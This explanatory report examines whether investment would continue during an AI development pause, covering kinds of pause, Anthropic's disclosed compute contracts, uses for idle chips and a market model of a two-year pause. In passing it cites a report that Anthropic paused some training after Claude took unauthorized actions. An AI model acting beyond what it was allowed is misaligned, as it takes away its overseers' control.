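# Would investment continue during an AI development pause, and would the pause still work?

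## What is an AI pause, and how does money reach AI development?

An AI pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a stated part of AI development, either voluntary or required by law. Most proposals concern training, the process that creates or improves a model. A developer runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output improves. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Largely the same chips can do either job, so they would still be useful for inference under a rule against training.

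Pause proposals usually aim at frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. Developers keep most of these closed, which means customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download and run.

The present debate goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and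 independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. The letter sets no limit on raising money, ordering chips or building data centres; the closest it comes is a request that regulators track large pools of computing power. It also doesn't specify how to measure "more powerful". This omission drew immediate criticism. For example, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, asked which metric would define the forbidden size and who would measure it.

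By late 2026, the heads of leading laboratories were calling for slower progress, or "pacing". Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause was infeasible and undesirable but a slowdown was necessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed limits on superintelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Some months earlier, employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, should one become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

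### Four measures that go by the name of a pause

The idea of halting training above a threshold comes directly from the 2023 letter. The most exact version is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers expect superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, to end in human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The treaty would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low, since a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a common type in 2024,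 could reach it in roughly two to four weeks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation.

Such a rule would directly stop only some AI spending. Developers would stop paying for large training runs, but they could still run existing models for customers. Chip factories could keep producing, because Scher and colleagues would track new chips without banning them. Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, into a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these achieve the same capability with less compute, and that would affect research budgets and salaries. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

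Other training halts aren't defined by a number. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, proposes pausing "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. A company can also halt on its own. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit.

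During a release halt, a developer can still train models but keeps them private or shares them only with chosen partners. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures. In practice, companies combine different types of pause. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training without stopping either altogether, and Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company still pays those engineers. A release halt does not directly reduce spending, but it reduces income because customers cannot pay for a model they cannot use. The developer still has to pay for the compute used to train it. Meanwhile, staff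 can use the unreleased model to build the next one.

For that reason, some proposals combine the two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Halt" to mean a global moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Because it covers deployment, a Halt would affect revenue as well as research.

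A pause could also take the form of a ban on building data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. His office's press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of an AI data centre could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed laws on several matters, including federal review of AI products before release. A site would count if it developed or ran models at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Because construction could not "proceed", work on half-finished buildings would have to stop. "Upgrading" might well cover new chips in an old building, since the bill's definition of a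 data centre includes the server racks. The bill would also bar exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws, which would reduce chip makers' foreign sales.

Such a law therefore directly targets capital spending, the money that goes into long-lived assets such as buildings, power supply and chips. It does not directly target training, so a laboratory could begin its largest training run yet on its existing machines the day after the law took effect.

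State and local versions are weaker. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York suspended the state's discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Applications that officials had already judged complete could go ahead, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Those reasons had little to do with what AI models can do. By August most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

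Finally, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that it "does not mean halting model training". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the most detailed list of methods in *How to pace the US frontier*. One method is to fix how companies divide their compute. For example, at least 70% could go to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another is to have companies wait after training a model before using it for AI research, and the group suggests nine months. Lotz reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

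Total spending on compute need not fall under rules like these, because money can move from one use of the chips to another. This holds even for a complete pause in capabilities. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could enforce one by raising the share for outside customers to 100%. Any compute that a company did not sell would have to sit idle, but the company would keep earning revenue from its existing models.

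### From the investor to the chip maker

Suppose a pension fund puts one dollar into a company that develops frontier models. The fund may buy shares or lend the dollar at interest. The developer spends part of it on salaries and data, but its largest cost is usually computing power. Few developers own enough, so most of the dollar goes to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

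The cloud provider needs data centres and chips. It either builds the data centres itself or pays a builder, and the money goes towards land, construction, cooling equipment and a connection to the electricity grid. It buys the chips from a chip maker, most often Nvidia. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories to make them, so it pays some of the money to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and to memory makers.

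In practice, the same company can appear at several points in this chain. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so it pays itself at several of these steps. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in developers that are also their customers, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as revenue.

Every company in the chain has to commit money well before anyone uses the compute. The chip maker must reserve factory capacity and memory ahead of its own sales, because a chip spends months in production and a new factory takes years to build. The data-centre builder faces the slowest step, which is getting electric power. In New York alone, Davis Polk notes, data-centre projects asking for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in July 2026, and more than 8 of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025. Twelve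 gigawatts would supply about nine million homes, by Reuters' rule of thumb. Many of these projects will never be built, but a builder that has not yet applied still has to join the back of the queue. Utilities may also have to strengthen the grid for a customer that could later drop out. Hochul told state officials to consider an insurance pool, funded by data centres, to cover that risk.

Lenders seldom finance a large data center until a tenant has committed to it, so the cloud provider signs a lease, often for ten years or more, before the building exists. The cloud provider in turn wants a large developer to promise payment before it fills the building with chips that lose value every year. This promise is often a take-or-pay contract, under which the developer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the computing power it has bought. Developers accept these terms because compute is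 scarce and a rival may reserve it first. To make a credible promise, a developer needs cash or firm pledges from investors before its new model has earned anything.

Suppose a developer plans a large training run for January 2028. It needs working chips in late 2027 and a powered building to house them by the middle of that year. Construction might have begun in 2026, and the site's owner would have applied for grid power even earlier. If a government forbade the run in the autumn of 2027, nearly everyone involved would already have spent or promised the money.

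### Three kinds of money and two claims

"Investment" covers two kinds of money that a pause would affect differently. The first is money already owed when the pause begins, including minimum payments for compute, leases, chip orders past their cancellation date, and interest on loans. Companies would still have to pay these sums unless their contracts allowed otherwise, even if investors lost confidence. The second is new investment that nobody has yet promised, such as the next funding round or the next data centre. It depends on how investors expect a pause to affect future profits, and they can withhold it immediately.

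Another source of spending is actors outside the pause, such as companies in a country that has not joined, developers whose training runs stay below the threshold, or laboratories that decline to follow a voluntary halt. The worry that others will keep spending makes laboratories reluctant to stop on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports AI leaders agreeing that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single laboratory "can afford to pull the brake alone".

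Two claims about pauses depend on this money. The first is that deals in progress would continue and weaken the pause. Chips would arrive and data centres would open on schedule, so developers would end the pause with far more compute than they had at the start, which would reduce any time the pause had gained. In the version that Brookings published in 2023, foreign governments and companies would continue to invest in large systems while American ones paused.

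The second claim is that a pause would drive AI work into secrecy and away from open release. According to the same Brookings commentary, violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have endless lawful uses. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others stop could inherit the lead.

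Open releases could end during a pause for two reasons. A developer that had trained a forbidden model would expose itself by publishing the weights. Regulators might also single out open-weight models because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* observes, developers have very little control over how people use a model once it is open. Secret training and the loss of open models could each happen without the other. A law could end new open releases without driving any training underground, and secret training could continue while older open-weight models stayed free to download.

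## What has already been promised, and what would it be used for during a pause?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to disclose much of what it owes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public share offering in November 2026. The 10 November version lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

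A ban on training would leave most of these payments in place. How many depends on the wording of each contract.

### What each contract obliges Anthropic to pay

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are take-or-pay. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would pay both companies minimum sums "regardless of usage". It wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference", and said similar terms applied to Amazon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The Amazon minimum is $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The Google minimum, which runs from April 2026 to July 2033, rose from $111.1 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in the October filing. By 2 November it was about $121 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

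If Anthropic had used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion and get no computing in return. Mint's *Explained* describes this as a "true-up" provision. Anthropic can leave the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach (a serious failure to do what the contract requires) and doesn't fix it. A government ban on training would not be a breach by Amazon, so it would not allow Anthropic to leave, although a court might still decide that the ban excused payment.

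The long window makes the clause less severe for a short pause. If only the total counts, Anthropic could buy less during a six-month halt, buy more in the years after it, and owe nothing extra. The minimum becomes a burden if a pause lasts for years or demand never catches up.

Microsoft's contract runs from November 2026 to May 2033. The minimum was $31.4 billion in the draft and at least $44.9 billion in the October filing. Anthropic can cancel the contract if Microsoft breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also drop any batch of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

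Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom instead of buying a service. Broadcom produces TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses as an alternative to Nvidia's. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $161.2 billion in rent, before interest, under five-year leases. Some of the chips came into use in 2026, and more will follow from 2027. Neither side can cancel except after a default, so Anthropic owes the rent whether it trains models on the machines, serves customers with them or switches them off.

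Under an unusual side agreement, Anthropic may cover some of its rent by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, which are loans that Broadcom can exchange for Anthropic shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and Broadcom could convert the notes at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If a pause reduced Anthropic's sales, the company could therefore still pay its rent, at its shareholders' expense.

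The contract with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is much easier to cancel. It covers up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing into 2029, compared with $84.5 billion in the draft. Its initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026, when it would pay about $3.1 billion a month. If a training ban began on 1 April 2027 and Anthropic gave notice the same day, it would owe roughly $9 billion more and avoid about $56 billion in payments up to the end of 2028.

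The table below compares the draft that Reuters saw with the later amounts from Tom's Hardware and Hindustan Times. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips, and AMD is a rival chip maker.

| Supplier | Draft, reported in September | Later amount, with date of filing | When Anthropic can stop paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | About $161 billion (2 November) | After a default |
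| Google | At least $111.1 billion | About $121 billion (2 November) | If Google commits a breach and doesn't fix it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion (2 November) | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | About $110 billion (2 November) | If Amazon commits a breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion (26 October) | If Microsoft commits a breach and doesn't fix it, or for undelivered batches |
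| Nscale | None | Up to $44.6 billion (26 October) | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or doesn't fix a breach |
| Lambda | None | About $41.3 billion (26 October) | If Lambda misses delivery milestones or doesn't fix a breach; $34.9 billion also depends on a building lease |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | More than $20 billion, no fixed sum (2 November) | If AMD commits a breach and doesn't fix it |
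| Google and others, for later TPUs | None | $125–150 billion, no fixed sum (2 November) | Payment depends on the capacity that suppliers make available |

### Why the published totals differ

Three totals appeared within five weeks, and they measure different things. The first, $518 billion, comes from the confidential draft that Reuters reported on 29 September and is the sum of the amounts for the six suppliers in the table's second column. Anthropic described about 80% of it as non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts add up to $413.7 billion, which is 80% of the total.

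The second figure is about $807 billion, from the public filing of 26 October. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch attribute it to the New York Times, which tallied the most that the listed contracts could cost. Tom's Hardware separately reached the same maximum. The largest part of the $289 billion increase over the draft is $150 billion, the top estimate for later TPUs. Nscale and Lambda add $86 billion, SpaceXAI adds $36 billion, and higher minimums at Microsoft and Google account for the remaining $17 billion. The total mixes minimums with caps and estimates, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warns against treating it as a measure of fixed liabilities.

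On 2 November, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion. This covers purchase commitments and leases entered into as of 30 September, according to Financial Express (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar amount. Those deals are for the later TPUs and the AMD chips. Without them, the deals in the table add up to only about $640 billion, so Anthropic's total must include at least $250 billion that is not in the press tallies.

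Much of that is probably data-centre leases. Anthropic has begun a programme in which partners provide land, power and day-to-day operation while it leases the computing capacity directly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Some of the committed spending falls between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK, but none of the contracts in the table lasts beyond 2036.

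The $900.9 billion figure updates this last total. It is still too high an estimate of the commitments Anthropic could never escape, because the company can cancel the SpaceXAI deal. But even if the total includes all $120.5 billion of that deal, subtracting it leaves about $780 billion.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, or 8%, falls due in the first year. Anthropic could pay that even if a pause began tomorrow. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, enough to cover the first-year payments twice before counting any sales or the proceeds of its share offering. Chips would also keep arriving, because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times. Most of what arrived during a six-month pause would have been ordered well before the pause began.

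A longer pause would be harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract, which accounts for about $37 billion of the yearly cost, would reduce the total to about $66 billion. Anthropic could then cover the other four contracts without any growth in sales, but it would have almost nothing left for salaries or other suppliers.

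### OpenAI and the cloud providers

OpenAI's commitments are larger. By November 2025, the company had committed more than $1.4 trillion to long-term infrastructure through deals with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and the large cloud providers, according to Insider.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report on one of Anthropic's building plans. That figure is a year old and doesn't show how much OpenAI could cancel. Partners may also cover some of the spending. For example, Reuters describes Stargate as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX.

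Cloud providers are the sellers in many of these contracts, and they report what customers have agreed to buy but not yet received as "backlog". According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, Google's cloud backlog is hundreds of billions of dollars, and its deal with Anthropic appears in Google's filings only as part of that total. Counting Anthropic's commitments to Google on top of the backlog would therefore count the same money twice.

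A cloud provider still has to pay its own suppliers if a developer defaults, so even a large backlog is less secure when it depends heavily on one or two developers. Google and Amazon could absorb such a loss more easily than Nscale or Lambda.

### Where the promises are weaker

Anthropic's own customers have promised it relatively little. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, compared with commitments of $900.9 billion. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

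Whether those customers would leave depends on who has paused. If every leading developer stopped training, no rival could offer a newer model, so customers would have little reason to switch. If Anthropic stopped alone, a customer could move to OpenAI or Google within weeks, and Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same minimum payments under its take-or-pay contracts. These contracts therefore make it much riskier for one company to pause voluntarily than for all of them to pause together.

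Some of the suppliers' money comes from outside lenders. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, says Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. That may be why Broadcom had to guarantee part of the financing. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between what the equipment sells for and 72.5% of the outstanding amount.

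Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion. The guaranteed level is 72.5% of $40 billion, or $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. If the equipment sold for only $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion and the lenders would still lose $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion.

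A training ban would make a low resale price more likely, because other developers would also need fewer chips. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune, according to UA.News, that TPUs are already harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers use them. Lenders might then refuse to finance the next purchase on the same terms, but they could not undo the leases Anthropic had already signed.

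Other suppliers release money as they install equipment. Amazon, for example, will provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. This financing could continue under a ban on training, which would not stop anyone from installing machines, but a ban on building data centres would probably delay it.

The same difference affects the clauses on late delivery. Lambda has yet to lease a building for most of the capacity it has promised. If it doesn't in time, either side can end $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion contract. Anthropic can also leave the Nscale contract in limited cases, including missed delivery targets, and Nscale bills it only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. These terms and those for Microsoft's undelivered batches apply to contracts worth about $131 billion.

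A training ban would not delay construction, so it would trigger none of these exits. A law like Senator Sanders's data-centre moratorium could trigger several of them, because it would stop work on half-finished sites. It could release Anthropic from payments that would still be due under a training ban. Anthropic might not want to be released, though, because it has told investors that access to computing power is becoming the main constraint on AI development, and a site it gave up could go to a competitor once the moratorium ended.

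### How much computing power a training ban would free

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion (27%) went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million (7%), which leaves at least $5.9 billion (66%) for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, serving paying customers took as much as 44% of the spending. Although sales grew 14-fold in that time, Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew faster than its spending on serving customers.

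The split is approximate because Anthropic runs its chips as a single shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them between training, research and serving. The $66 also covers much more than the large runs that a pause would forbid. It includes small experiments, safety research and staff use of Claude, all of which most training bans would allow.

If Anthropic had 100 identical chips and divided them in the same proportions as its spending, 66 would be used for research. If half of those were doing training that a ban would forbid, the ban would free 33 chips. The half is a guess. A ban with a high threshold would free fewer chips, and a ban on all capabilities research would free more.

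If Anthropic moved those 33 chips to paying customers, it would have 60 chips serving them instead of 27. Sales would have to rise to about 2.2 times their present level to keep all 60 busy, assuming prices and efficiency stayed the same. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. At that pace, customers would be using all 60 chips in a little over six months. At half the pace, it would take about a year.

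Customers seem to want more than Anthropic can supply. The company told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". In the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity to keep up with demand, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. Its total compute bill for that quarter was about $9.9 billion, though some of the $5 billion may cover later months. Chips freed from training by a pause could immediately replace rentals like these. The purchase shows that demand exceeded what Anthropic had planned for, but not how many customers were still waiting afterward.

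As new chips arrive, it becomes harder to find work for all of them. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is about 1.8 times the annualized third-quarter compute bill. Payments don't match capacity exactly, since Anthropic may pay for some equipment before or after it starts using it, but the increase suggests that the 100 chips could become roughly 200 within a year. The next table shows where 200 chips might go after a one-year training ban. It assumes that free access and permitted research stay the same size, and that each dollar of sales needs as much computing as before.

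| Use | Before the ban | After a year, sales growing 47% a quarter | After a year, sales growing 23% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 27 | 125 | 62 |
| Free access | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Permitted research and internal use | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Forbidden training | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare | 0 | 35 | 98 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The faster case would take quarterly revenue from $17 billion to about $79 billion, which is hard to believe. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. It has also told investors that its success depends largely on its ability to keep developing the most advanced models, which a training ban would prevent. Even the slower case would take quarterly revenue to about $39 billion, and it would leave nearly half of the chips unused.

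### What the spare chips could do

A chip under a take-or-pay contract costs Anthropic about the same whether it is busy or idle, so almost any use is better than none. The simplest use is to sell more computing at a lower price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. If it halved its prices, it would still receive 50 cents for work that costs about 15 cents to serve. Customers would then run longer tasks and use Claude for jobs that are too expensive today. Universities or governments could do the same if Anthropic offered them free or cheap access.

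Safety research could use another part of the spare capacity. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 25% of their compute for published safety research, which for Anthropic would mean at least 50 of its 200 chips. Fifty chips would be about half of the spare capacity in the slower case, though somewhat less would be needed if some of the 33 research chips already do such work. It's unclear whether safety researchers would have enough useful experiments to run on 50 chips, because a company can double its number of chips in a year much more easily than it can double the number of people who know what to test.

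Smaller training experiments could use almost any amount of computing power. In 13 weeks, a thousand H100 chips could finish three to six runs just below the size limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and a hundred thousand chips could finish 300 to 600. The treaty would let regulators refuse to approve most of these runs, but a ban that only set a maximum size would allow them all. Developers could then use hundreds of small runs to find methods that would improve the next large model they trained after the ban ended.

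Anthropic's staff could also run far more copies of existing models. They could have Claude write software, look for security flaws or plan experiments for the next model. None of this would count as training, although some of it would speed up later training.

Finally, Anthropic could reduce its compute supply. At full delivery, the SpaceXAI contract costs about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Measured by cost, the contract accounts for 94 of the 200 chips, so cancelling it could remove almost all of the spare capacity in the slower case. The chips would go back to SpaceXAI, which also develops AI models and would have to find another tenant or use for them under the same ban.

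## Would investors keep putting in new money?

Existing contracts mean a lot of spending would continue during a pause, but new investment is optional. Investors can commit money now or wait to see what happens, and the threat of a pause affects which is more profitable.

### Why a possible pause can delay spending or speed it up

Economists call an investment irreversible when the investor can't get most of the money back after changing plans. A data centre largely fits this description, because few other businesses need a building with so much power and cooling. Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a company may sensibly postpone such an investment even when it expects to profit, because committing now means giving up the chance to wait for news before deciding.

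Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a data centre that costs $10 billion. The data centre will be worth $15 billion if there is no pause and $6 billion if there is one. The company puts the chance of a pause at 30% and will know in a year whether there will be one. If it builds now, the data centre is worth $12.3 billion on average (70% of $15 billion plus 30% of $6 billion), so the expected profit is $2.3 billion. If it waits, it builds only if there is no pause. That gives it a 70% chance of making $5 billion, or $3.5 billion on average. Because the profit comes a year later, it is worth about $3.2 billion today at an interest rate of 10%. The company does better by waiting, although building now would also be profitable on average.

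More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two possible values were $17 billion and $1.3 billion, the average would stay the same, but waiting would be worth about $4.5 billion. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel calculated in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) that, under plausible conditions, a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

Waiting makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there afterwards. An AI company that waits can lose its place in the queue for grid power, a tenant or a year of sales. If a year's delay reduced the good outcome in the first example from $15 billion to $13 billion, waiting would be worth only $1.9 billion, and the company should build now. Waiting is expensive when compute is scarce, which helps explain why AI companies may keep investing while politicians debate a pause.

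An expected ban can even bring spending forward. Hans-Werner Sinn argued in *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008) that owners of oil, gas and coal who expect ever stricter climate rules will sell more fuel before the rules arrive. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found a similar response among forest owners in North Carolina. Federal law restricts logging there around the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines. Across more than 1,000 forest plots, owners close to known colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger.

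A ban on building data centres could have the same effect if it spared existing sites. In the example, an exempt site might be worth $18 billion during a pause, because nobody could build a competitor. Building now would then earn $5.9 billion on average, while waiting would still earn $3.2 billion. If the chance of a ban rose from 30% to 60%, building now would earn about $6.8 billion. Without the exemption, the same rise would turn the expected profit into a loss of $0.4 billion.

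A law's wording therefore affects spending before it takes effect. An exemption for completed applications, like New York's, rewards companies that file early. Senator Sanders's bill would stop construction at half-finished sites, so builders would gain only by finishing before the law took effect. A training ban would encourage laboratories to finish large training runs before the deadline, since they could sell the models throughout the pause. It would also discourage them from ordering chips for delivery after that date.

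### A model of a two-year compulsory pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of such a shock in May 2026. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a certain power and slow the growth of AI capabilities to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Spending on training immediately falls by 90%. Some of the unused computing power goes to customers at lower prices.

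The table shows what happens to share values in his central case. "Large cloud companies" here means Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
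| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total (S&P 500) | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year. McCluskey assumes that markets briefly overreact, partly because investors who have borrowed to buy shares must sell when prices fall.

Customers keep buying AI in this scenario. The sector's revenue falls only slightly, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, then rises to $1.22 trillion in 2029, while the pause is still in force. Investors lose because they had expected $2.43 trillion for 2029.

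A fall in share prices can reduce investment by making new money harder to raise. A laboratory worth $1 trillion can raise $60 billion by selling a 6% stake. After a 69% fall, the same stake would bring in less than $19 billion, and the laboratory would have to sell about 19% to raise the original sum. Its existing shareholders might refuse. A pause could therefore cut off a company's new funding while it still owes its suppliers every payment it has promised.

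McCluskey also varied his assumptions. The next table gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500 in each case.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Central case | Most severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI to economic growth | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Share of AI's value that needs new training runs | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| Growth in available compute | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
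| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Amount of easy work still left for AI to take on | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

The first two assumptions matter most. Varying them together produces falls of between 18.9% and 35.9%. Investors lose much less from a halt to training if existing models can already do most of the work that customers will pay for.

The length of the pause hardly affects the estimated fall. Doubling it from two years to four adds less than two percentage points, because McCluskey expects regulators to hold progress to half its unregulated rate after the pause ends. Before discounting, less than 1% of the AI revenue lost by 2040 is lost during the two pause years. Even in his mildest case, later progress is limited to 75% of the unregulated rate, so he gives no estimate for a pause that ends with a full-speed restart. Investors who were confident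 of such a restart would presumably sell less.

The results also depend on investors having very high expectations. McCluskey assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040 and AI revenue to reach $200 trillion that year, far more than the whole world economy produces today. He presents these numbers as a guess about what markets will believe and is less sure of them himself. If investors in 2028 are less optimistic, a pause would destroy less value. But a pause would also support share prices by lowering interest rates, which he expects to be about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

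The model's implied loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value is hard to reconcile with its other outputs. The loss is more than eleven times the combined value of every company in the first table. The percentage falls can't come directly from that number, so they must depend heavily on how McCluskey chose to scale it down.

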